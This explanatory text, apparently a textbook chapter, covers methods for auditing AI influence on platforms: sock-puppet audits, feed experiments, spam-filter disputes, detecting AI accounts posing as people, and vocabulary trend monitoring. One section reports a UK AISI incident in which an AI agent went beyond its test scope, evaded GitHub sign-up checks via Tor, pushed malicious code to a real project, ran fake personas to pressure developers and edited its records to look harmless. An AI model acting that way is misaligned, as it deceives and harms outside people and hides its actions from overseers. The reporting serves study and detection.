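An AI system can change a conversation just by choosing which messages people see. Suppose the tenants' app adds a citywide feed. Tenants write 200 posts in a day, half of them complaints about landlords, and each tenant has time to read 20. A random selection would show each tenant about ten complaints. If the ranking algorithm shows six instead, tenants will think fewer of their neighbours are angry, and some may decide not to complain themselves.

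A paired audit would find nothing, because the text of every post is intact. A single tenant couldn't detect the tilt either. Even a random feed would show six or fewer complaints to about one tenant in twenty, and no tenant knows how many complaints were available to show. A low count may also reflect what that tenant usually clicks on. But if a hundred tenants pooled their records and the average was six, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

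Auditors therefore have to compare what many users see. They can do this with test accounts, records from real users, browser extensions or randomised experiments.

### Sock-puppet accounts

A sock-puppet account is a test account that an auditor runs to record what a platform shows to a given kind of user. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) sets out a procedure in three phases:

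1. Setting: give every puppet a fresh browser with no history. In this audit, each puppet then watches a sports video.
2. Exposure: give groups of puppets different histories. Here, each of six groups visits 20 randomly chosen news articles of a different type.
3. Measurement: compare what the platform recommends before and after the exposure, and over the following days.

The auditor also has to check that the platform registered the difference between the groups. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts created for the study and found that passively watching partisan videos wasn't enough to make TikTok's recommendations partisan. The researchers therefore added searches for partisan channels and checked the political leaning of the videos TikTok then recommended. Without this check, an auditor could see identical comment sections and wrongly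 conclude that TikTok doesn't tailor them to a user's politics.

Comparing identical accounts is also useful, because it measures how much feeds vary for no obvious reason. If the feeds of two puppets with the same history have 70% of their posts in common, and those of a left-leaning and a right-leaning puppet have 62% in common, only the eight-point difference can be due to politics.

The same method works for search. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, recorded search results as well as homepage, sidebar and autoplay recommendations. The researchers used computers inside the country and used each puppet only once so that one run couldn't influence the next.

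Auditors can use sock puppets to isolate how a platform responds to a difference they control. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that real users' activity doesn't obscure the result. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 puppets on X for six weeks during the US presidential election. They found that the algorithm concentrated exposure on a few very popular users, whatever the puppet's political profile.

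Puppets don't capture how real people behave. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, acknowledges that real users have browsing histories, respond to other signals and are less single-minded than its puppets. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), researchers tried to make puppets more realistic by basing their personas on survey data and letting a language model choose their actions. They argue that the model's biases cancel out when they compare the same persona under different conditions. That works only if the biases are the same in each condition, which is doubtful if the model reacts differently to different posts.

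Results can also go out of date quickly. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier puppet studies. They found that small changes, such as slightly different topics or actions, could affect the results. Following an account through TikTok's website didn't seem to work at all. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several kinds of puppet before concluding much from it.

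### Records donated by real users

In data donation, real users voluntarily give researchers records of what they were shown or sent. It usually takes four steps:

1. Recruit users who differ in the relevant way, such as tenants and landlords.
2. Ask them to download their records from the platform, which some laws entitle them to do.
3. Remove personal details before the files leave the donor's computer.
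4. Compare what the groups saw, allowing for differences in age, location and interests.

The auditor can't assume that the platform's file is complete. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) tested this by running sock puppets on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and logging everything the puppets did, so that each log could be compared with the file the platform supplied. The study also collected files from real users, because a platform might handle a puppet's data differently.

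Donated data shows what real people saw, including on their phones if the platform logs it, but it can't easily show why they saw it. If landlords see fewer complaints than tenants do, the algorithm may be hiding complaints from landlords, or it may have stopped showing them because landlords scrolled past so many. Donors may also be unrepresentative, since people who already distrust a platform might be keener to donate, and organisers of a rent strike might be too worried about their privacy. This bias matters more now that X has closed the interface researchers used to collect data, which leaves them dependent on willing users, as *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) explains.

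### Browser extensions that record or re-rank a feed

A browser extension, a small program that a user adds to a web browser, can save a feed exactly as it appears, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the platform's records. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used one to save the first 100 posts that each participant would see in X's algorithmic feed and the first 100 in its chronological feed. Both lists came from the same person's account, so differences between participants couldn't explain what the algorithm added or left out. But the extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, and just 784 of the 6,043 people who completed the opening survey ran it.

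An extension can also change the feed, which lets researchers test a ranking method without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their earlier preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how it worked:

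1. The extension intercepted the feed and sent the posts to the researchers' server.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. It flagged posts that contained at least four.
3. For one group, the server moved flagged posts far down the feed. For another, it inserted extra flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds.
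4. Each group had its own control group, whose members installed the same extension but saw their feeds in the original order.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. People in the first group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than their controls. Their feelings toward the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People in the second group saw 23% more flagged posts, and their feelings became 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

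Both intervals almost reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects they found with about three years of change in American attitudes. This comparison makes the effects sound more durable than the evidence shows, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

About 74% of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed changes the researchers hadn't made. This is good evidence that whoever controls the order of posts can shift people's feelings without most of them noticing. Re-ranking posts in the browser measures how people respond to an order the researchers chose, but can't detect what the platform's own algorithm does before the posts arrive, so the study doesn't show whether X itself shifts people's feelings this way.

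### A randomised experiment on X's feed

Researchers can test how a platform's real algorithm affects people by randomly assigning users to have it or not. Gauthier and colleagues did this without X's help because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

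At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the study contained two experiments. One tested switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began without it, and the other tested switching it off among the 3,759 who began with it. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
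|---|---|---|
| Conservative attitudes to policies and current news, combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |

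Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and hostility. People who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the Trump investigations unacceptable. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that these shifts came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to be sure.

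The recorded feeds suggest a reason. Conservative posts were 19.9% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts only 3.1% more likely. Posts from political activists appeared 27.4% more often, and those from news organisations 58.1% less often. However, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the algorithm might favour conservative activists because their posts are popular, not because anyone at X wanted to help conservatives. The experiment measured the algorithm's effect but did not establish why it leans conservative.

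Like the random holdouts, the experiment may also miss effects on the whole network. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that a chronological feed consistently reduced segregation in the debate as a whole, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individuals' polarisation.

### Whether switching the algorithm off reversed the changes

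Switching the algorithm off didn't make people's attitudes less conservative. The combined measure moved by only 0.017 standard deviations (P = 0.453, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.06), whereas a full reversal of the effect of switching it on would have been −0.12. A small sample is unlikely to explain the difference, since the group that had the algorithm switched off was three times as large as the group that had it switched on.

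But nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The participants who switched it off had already been using it before the study, many perhaps for years. So the results don't directly show that opinions acquired in seven weeks last after the algorithm is switched off.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting influence because it changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched (95% interval 2.6 to 15.5). This comparison relies on the small group who ran the extension, but it fits the explanation well, because people who keep following those accounts still see their posts when the algorithm is off.

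The asymmetry could also have arisen because the two groups were different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so chronological users had chosen theirs, and they were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but a trait the survey didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still explain it. A better test would switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch a random half of them back.

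The safest approach for an auditor is to test a feature on people who haven't used it yet, because turning off a long-established algorithm and finding no change doesn't show that it never influenced anyone.

### An unrecorded change in the Facebook experiment

Random assignment doesn't protect an experiment against a change to the algorithm that affects only one group, as happened in a study of the 2020 US election.

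Working with Meta, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Facebook users a chronological feed from September 24 to December 23, 2020. They found no detectable effect on political attitudes. They also reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ordinary algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which made Facebook's algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

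However, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the study didn't report 63 temporary "break-glass" changes Meta made to the algorithm around the election. Meta intended these changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

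A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or 59.1 units for every 100. If the temporary changes cut the algorithmic feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. The usual algorithm would then have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22%.

This probably overstates the distortion because the experiment began several weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't match exactly, and they also measured untrustworthiness differently from Guess and colleagues. The critique shows that the result may not apply to the algorithm Facebook normally used, but it doesn't show that the experiment measured the wrong thing for those three months.

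Guess and colleagues replied in their own letter. They had cautioned in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is true, but readers couldn't tell from it that the system had changed during the study. According to Courthouse News, the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta maintained that it had been forthcoming.

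Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes, and that a company could improve its algorithm while researchers are watching. As one precaution, an auditor can run a fixed set of sock puppets throughout an experiment, look for sudden changes in what the platform shows them, and analyse the periods before and after each change separately.

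### Sudden breaks in engagement

Auditors can also look for an unannounced change in public figures, such as how many views each post gets. A structural break is a point at which such a series abruptly starts to behave differently. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for one in the posts of X's owner, Elon Musk, from January to October 2024. Their method had three steps:

1. Collect the views, likes and reposts of Musk's account and of other prominent political accounts.
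2. Use a CUSUM, the cumulative sum described earlier, to find when engagement changed.
3. Compare Musk's increase after that date with the increase for the other accounts, a method called difference-in-differences.

The break came around July 13, the day Musk endorsed Donald Trump for president.

| Measure | Increase for Musk | Increase for other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% |
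| Likes | 186% | 130% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the rise for other accounts. That figure is less informative than the percentages because Musk started with far more views. If an account averaging 5 million views and one averaging 500,000 both grew by 57%, the larger account would gain about 2.6 million more views than the smaller one without any favouritism.

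Even the percentages have an obvious alternative explanation. Musk endorsed Trump shortly after the assassination attempt on Trump, and both events would have drawn attention to Musk's posts. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* criticises the working paper for not mentioning the assassination attempt, although the researchers did mention it in a later article. The comparison accounts can control for general excitement about the election, but not for the extra interest in Musk himself.

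A rise in views without a rise in likes per view can be a clue that an algorithm is pushing posts to people who aren't especially interested in them. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) found this pattern in Musk's posts on X in February 2023, when press reports alleged that the company's engineers had boosted them. His views jumped for a few days, but the probability that a viewer would interact didn't rise, and President Joe Biden's account showed no such jump.

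In 2024, by contrast, likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the other accounts, based on dividing the increases in the table. This suggests the change was at least partly due to more enthusiastic audiences. Musk's smaller rise could mean that X was also showing his posts to less interested people, but news coverage could have brought him such viewers too.

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five Republican-leaning accounts with five Democratic-leaning ones. Views of the Republican-leaning accounts rose more after mid-July, but reposts showed no significant partisan difference. This is weak evidence of bias because, as Pixel Envy observes, the Democrats were politicians while the Republican-leaning accounts belonged to commentators and Donald Trump Jr.

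In *What Are the Politics of a Platform?*, Stray (2026) thinks user behaviour is the more likely reason that right-leaning accounts reach more people on X. These accounts are fewer but larger, and their followers are more engaged. He guesses that Musk isn't tilting the algorithm, but says nobody outside X can be sure. Graham and Andrejevic agree that they can't confirm the cause without access to the company's systems. An auditor can use a structural break to decide when to investigate, but a ranking algorithm that responds to popularity can produce one without anyone changing its code.

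### Inboxes and spam filters

The dispute over Gmail's spam filter shows how hard it is to separate bias from differences between senders. The 2020 audit by Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail sent more right-wing emails to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo sent more left-wing ones. Republicans have since repeatedly accused Google of bias. A federal appeals court rejected the Republican National Committee's lawsuit in January 2026, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026), but it ruled on whether the party had a valid legal claim and didn't measure what the filter does.

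A more recent count still shows a gap. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, describes a study of more than 12,000 emails over 90 days by a group called Inbox.GOP. Democratic emails reached the inbox 64% of the time and Republican ones 46%. As in the 2020 audit, though, the two parties sent different emails in different ways.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports a plausible explanation from experts who track spam. They say filters block emails from WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, more often than those from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, because WinRed's sending methods are more spam-like. In late July 2025, emails with WinRed links hit spam traps (addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail) about four times as often as those with ActBlue links, according to Krebs figures cited in the Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations*.

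A study by researchers at the universities of Iowa and Alabama provides better evidence about the mechanism. According to Blaze Media's *Republican emails went to spam. Google denies it was political bias* (2026), they found that Republican emails returned to inboxes after Google stopped using a particular blocklist in September 2025. They estimate that the filtering had cost Republicans $117 million in donations. Google disputes their methods. This shift is much easier to interpret than the break in Musk's engagement because it coincides with a known change to the filter. But even if the blocklist caused the filtering, it may have been reacting to the spam-trap hits. Blaze Media, which is sympathetic to the Republicans, concedes that the study doesn't establish political bias.

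An auditor could test these explanations by sending matched emails from new web domains with identical sending histories. Half would contain a WinRed link and half an ActBlue link, and within each half, the text would be randomly assigned to support Republicans or Democrats. If only the link affects filtering, the filter is probably reacting to the platform's reputation. If emails with the same link are filtered differently depending on the party they support, political bias becomes much more likely. The auditor should use ordinary people's accounts as well as new ones, in case the filter adapts to what each user opens.

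The baseline changed again in August 2026, when Google announced a verification programme that lets political campaigns avoid its spam filter (Campbell, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found it unclear whether the change would help one party more than the other. Auditors now need to record which campaigns have joined, because a party whose campaigns sign up more readily will reach more inboxes, even if Google applies the same rules to both parties.

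## Finding AI accounts that pose as people

A platform can deliver every message intact and rank posts fairly even when some of its accounts are AI posing as people. Suppose 20 tenants in a forum have commented on a renovation plan, 12 against it and eight in favour. If the landlord then uses a language model to run five more accounts that support the plan, the forum shows 13 in favour and 12 against. Opponents now seem to be in the minority, and some may stop objecting. Delivery tests and feed audits would find nothing wrong, because the platform treats the fake tenants like everyone else.

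Disguised AI accounts can shift opinion just as a biased writing tool does. Suppose that, in the network model Tsirtsis and colleagues used, a tenth of what everyone reads comes from AI accounts that always express an opinion of 0.7. The equations are then the same as in the earlier worked example, and the average opinion again moves from 0.5 to 0.557.

### The University of Zurich experiment

In November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began secretly running AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award it a "delta". The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View* (2025), describes how the accounts worked:

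1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. Language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament.
4. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of around 15 minutes.

| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that earned a delta (95% interval) |
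|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12 to 23) |
| Personalised | The post, plus the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by an AI from past posts | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model trained on earlier comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human comparison | – | 3% (2 to 3) |

Some accounts used invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts posing as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

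According to the draft, which covers four months, no user raised concerns in that time that an AI was writing the comments. Some users may have suspected it but kept quiet. The experiment came to light because the researchers emailed the forum's moderators, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators told the forum on April 26, 2025.

Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of the experiment only after it had ended, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts the researchers disclosed, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, which describes the order of events as unclear. Reddit may have caught accounts that looked fake without knowing who ran them. It caught 62% of the 34 accounts unaided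 if it removed all 21 before the disclosure, and a smaller share if some removals came later.

### What the disputed results show

The claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people is weaker than it sounds. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that weren't later deleted. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would exaggerate the AI's persuasiveness. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, a rate of just under 8%. That is still nearly three times the human rate, but the comment total presumably includes follow-ups, so the rates aren't strictly comparable.

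The human comparison group also includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even people who put in little effort, whereas the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing their accounts with individual users, and the personalised replies ranked above about 98% of the forum's most successful debaters. But those debaters may have been honest about who they were, so the experiment can't separate the AI's skill at arguing from the advantage of inventing relevant experience. There is also no good evidence that profiling people helped, since the personalised and generic results were almost the same.

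A delta records that one person reconsidered, but the draft reports no later check on whether the change lasted. It also doesn't measure whether the accounts changed what the forum as a whole seemed to believe. The finding most relevant to detection is that 34 AI accounts took part in a busy forum for months without users openly challenging them.

### The ethical objections

The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". She objected to manipulating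 people through deception without their consent. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would lose trust that they were talking to people, which would damage a forum that depends on it. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, which she wrote with two colleagues, calls the experiment unethical.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its members. This is much less intrusive, but it can't show whether a live community would notice an AI. A university ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but defended publication because it considered the risks minimal. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the research was conducted.

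### Fake identities in a UK government test

In July 2026, an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as opening accounts, invented people to win an argument with real software developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a small test network. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, after its permitted attempts failed, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for a project from which a machine in the network seemed to download software. The project's developers had no connection with the test. The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks using a proxy service and Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and submitted malicious code to the project.

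Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* recounts how Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, posted a warning about code that an account called miraholt31 had submitted to a project. The account insisted the code was harmless. A second account, posing as an engineer in Germany called Lena Brandt, agreed and pressed the project's maintainer to accept it. An AI agent controlled both accounts, but Demir had assumed he was arguing with a human. He said the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", but he held firm after checking the code with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The project's creator rejected the change.

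According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

AISI discovered the behaviour on July 28, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor. Staff found the malicious submission and stopped every run within an hour. They then searched the records of all 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

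### Linking accounts that act together

AISI could read the agent's records, but outsiders see only what the accounts do in public. A single disguised account may look like any other stranger. Several accounts under common control are easier to find because they tend to have too much in common. Coordination detection has four steps:

1. For each account, list when it posted, whom it replied to, and which links, phrases and arguments it used.
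2. Count how much each pair of accounts has in common.
3. Estimate how much they would have in common by chance.
4. Group the accounts whose overlap is far above chance and examine each group by hand.

For timing, the auditor can divide the period into $T$ hourly windows. If account A is active in a share $p_A$ of them, account B in a share $p_B$, and the two are independent, the expected number of windows in which both are active is

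$$T \, p_A \, p_B = 1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 2.5$$

for two accounts that are each active in 5% of 1,000 windows. Twenty coincidences would therefore call for an explanation, because the chance of that many is less than one in 100 billion. A threshold of ten would be too low for a large forum. With 10,000 such accounts, there are about 50 million pairs, and thousands of them would coincide at least ten times by luck.

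But real accounts are rarely independent. Suppose A and B live in the same time zone and post only in the evening, which covers 250 of the 1,000 windows. Each is then active in 20% of the evening windows, and the expected number of coincidences rises to $250 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 10$. If the city announces a rent increase and both post in each of the next ten evening windows, the expected number rises to about 17, so 20 coincidences would not be surprising.

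An auditor can allow for time zones by moving each account's activity to other days at random while keeping the time of day. This shuffle preserves the account's daily rhythm but breaks any coordination. The auditor repeats it thousands of times and checks how often the shuffled activity overlaps as much as the original activity did. To allow for news, the auditor can give less weight to hours when the whole forum was busy. Popular links and targets should also get less weight, because two accounts sharing a popular newspaper article is much weaker evidence of coordination than two accounts sharing an obscure web page.

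Real people coordinate too. If a tenants' union asks its members to post at noon on Tuesday, their posting times will overlap far more than they would by chance. The overlap shows only that the accounts are connected, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as matching sign-up details or invented biographies, to show that an AI runs them.

An operator can also avoid overlap by giving every account its own schedule, but avoiding it too carefully leaves evidence. Two independent accounts like those above would have no coincidences about 8% of the time, so one such pair isn't suspicious. But a group of 34 accounts contains 561 pairs, which would normally have about 1,400 coincidences in total. Finding almost none would be very strange, although an auditor would notice only if they already suspected the group.

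### Why varied text defeats older methods

Older bots often posted the same text, or a template with a few words changed, so software could find them by searching for near-duplicates. But a language model can word the same argument in many ways. One fake tenant might write, "The renovation will finally fix the damp, so a small rent rise is fair." Another might write, "My kid has asthma and these walls are mouldy. I'd pay a bit extra for a healthy flat." The two posts make the same case but have no three-word phrase in common.

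An auditor can compare the posts' embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning described earlier, instead of their words. This would probably link the two posts, but it would also link real tenants who agree about the damp. A method that tolerates more variation in wording is more likely to misclassify agreement as coordination, so content is better used alongside timing and targets than alone.

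Language models also make it harder to detect AI accounts by their stilted or irrelevant replies, because the models can respond to what someone has just said. One model in the Zurich experiment was trained on comments that had succeeded in the same forum. Its comments were the least persuasive of the three conditions, so imitating a community may make an account less persuasive.

### AI-text detectors and real users

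AI-text detectors estimate whether a model wrote a passage, not whether a person runs the account. Straight Arrow's *Bots took over the internet* reports estimates by Pangram, which sells such a detector, that a quarter of posts on X were entirely AI-generated and another quarter were written with AI help. Pangram's estimate for entirely AI-generated posts on LinkedIn was more than 40%. If these figures are roughly right, many real people must be posting AI text, especially on LinkedIn, which built a writing tool into its site. Some users of the newsletter platform Substack, which has partnered with Pangram, question the detector's accuracy.

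Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars missed most of the non-English AI text in their tests. Wrongly flagging human writing harms the people who wrote it. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human posts, someone who writes 100 posts would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

Requiring ten flagged posts out of 100 would almost eliminate cases where a human account is flagged by chance, but only if the detector's errors are independent from post to post. A detector that misclassifies one of a person's posts because of their style is likely to misclassify others too. Someone who writes formally, or uses AI to correct their English, could exceed any threshold. A flag is therefore a reason to look at an account's history. How often flags are right also depends on how common AI accounts are.

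### Account purges

Platforms sometimes remove suspected AI accounts in bulk. In 2026, X announced that it had removed about 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies. The news outlet Straight Arrow couldn't establish how X had identified them. Filippo Menczer, who studies bots at Indiana University, called the number "a tiny drop in the ocean", because Twitter suspended more accounts than that in an average week before generative AI became widespread. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that almost all spam on the site was done for money, and that spammers were already changing their methods to evade bans.

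The number of suspected AI accounts a platform removes isn't enough to tell how many AI accounts remain or how many of the removed accounts belonged to people. To estimate how many remain, the platform could let an independent auditor run a known set of AI accounts in closed test communities and count how many the platform catches. The auditor could also investigate a random sample of the removed accounts to estimate how many belonged to people. Counting successful appeals would give too low a figure, because some people who are wrongly banned leave without appealing.

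### Proof of personhood

A platform can ask users to prove that they are people instead of looking for fake accounts. Proof-of-personhood schemes may check an identity document, scan a face or iris, or rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. The stronger schemes give each person only one credential, so a landlord who wants 200 fake tenants would need the credentials of 200 people.

Users don't necessarily have to reveal their names to the forum. Cryptography can let them prove that they hold a valid credential and haven't already used it to join, without showing which credential it is. But the issuer may still hold sensitive records, and tenants who fear their landlord may not want to trust the issuer.

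A credential proves only that a person obtained it. The owner can still rent it out or post text that a language model wrote, so even a perfect scheme would limit the number of disguised accounts without removing them.

Biometric schemes can also turn away real people. To stop anyone from enrolling twice, the system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If a comparison wrongly finds a match with probability $f$ and $N$ people have enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

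$$1-(1-f)^N \approx Nf$$

when $Nf$ is small. Even if $f$ were one in a billion, a scheme with ten million members would wrongly reject about 1% of newcomers, or 10,000 of the next million. Others may lack the required documents or be unable to complete a scan. If a forum counts only verified members, it silences these people, so it needs another way for them to join, which someone running fake accounts will also try to use.

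## Monitoring trends in how a population speaks and behaves

An AI system can influence millions of people without producing a single suspicious message. Suppose the rewriting tool in the tenants' app often replaces "angry" with "concerned". Nobody would find it odd that a neighbour is concerned about a broken lift. But if the share of complaints containing "concerned" doubles across the city within months of the tool's launch, something has probably changed how tenants write, and the tool is an obvious possible cause.

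Trend monitoring looks for changes in a population's combined text or behaviour that covert AI manipulation could have caused. If the messages are public, an auditor can do this without the AI operator's cooperation. Monitoring can also detect effects on people who never use the AI. The main difficulty is that language and habits also change for other reasons, so the auditor needs a good estimate of how they would have changed without the AI.

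### ChatGPT's favourite words in podcasts

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's vocabulary in unscripted speech. A person who says "delve" in a spontaneous conversation has to come up with the word themselves, whereas someone can paste it into an essay without adopting it. The researchers have since enlarged the study, which now covers podcasts from 2017 to April 2026.

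To identify the words ChatGPT favours, they took texts that people had written before its release and asked GPT models to polish, improve or rephrase them. For each word, they compared the share of texts that contained it before editing ($p_{\text{human}}$) and afterwards ($p_{\text{GPT}}$), using the log-odds ratio:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

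A word scores zero if it is equally common before and after GPT edits the text. Nobody knows exactly how people use ChatGPT, so the researchers calculated the score for 1,000 random mixes of models, prompts and sources of scientific abstracts, and took the median. "Delve" scored more than 4, meaning the odds of finding it in an abstract were over 50 times higher after GPT's edits. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" also scored highly.

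The researchers then screened out scripted speech. They started with about 1.4 million English-language episodes and removed the very short and very long ones. They used software to separate the speakers in a ten-minute sample of each remaining episode, and kept episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. This still left scripted interviews, so they had people listen for filler words, hesitations and self-corrections, and rate samples on a scale from "clearly scripted" to "clearly spontaneous". They trained a classifier on these ratings, with an accuracy of about 90%, and used it to score all the episodes. After this screening, 824,634 episodes remained, or 737,083 hours of conversation.

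They also transcribed every episode with the same program, because they had noticed an unnatural rise in "um" in YouTube's own transcripts starting around May 2020. YouTube had probably switched to software that writes down filler words, and an auditor could easily mistake the effect of that switch for a change in how people talk.

### Building the counterfactual from other words

Yakura and colleagues then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They used a synthetic control, the weighted mix described earlier, but built it from words instead of channels.

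The words in the mix, called donors, should be ones that ChatGPT didn't affect. The researchers therefore kept only words with scores near zero and excluded the 20 closest in meaning to "delve", since people who start saying "delve" may say "explore" less. From the rest, they picked the 100 whose popularity had moved most like that of "delve" in the six years before the release. The control is

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_{j=1}^{100} w_j \, y_{j,t}, \qquad w_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

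where $y_{j,t}$ is how common donor $j$ was in month $t$, on a logarithmic scale. They chose the weights $w_j$ that best reproduced the history of "delve" before the release and then kept them fixed. Any gap that opened up afterwards between the real word and the control is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

Such a gap could still be a coincidence, so they ran two kinds of placebo test, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. In the first, they treated each of the 100 donors as if it were the word under study and measured how much worse its control fitted after the release. The p-value is

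$$p = \frac{r+1}{100+1}$$

where $r$ is the number of donors whose fit worsened at least as much as that of "delve". None did, so $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value this test can give.

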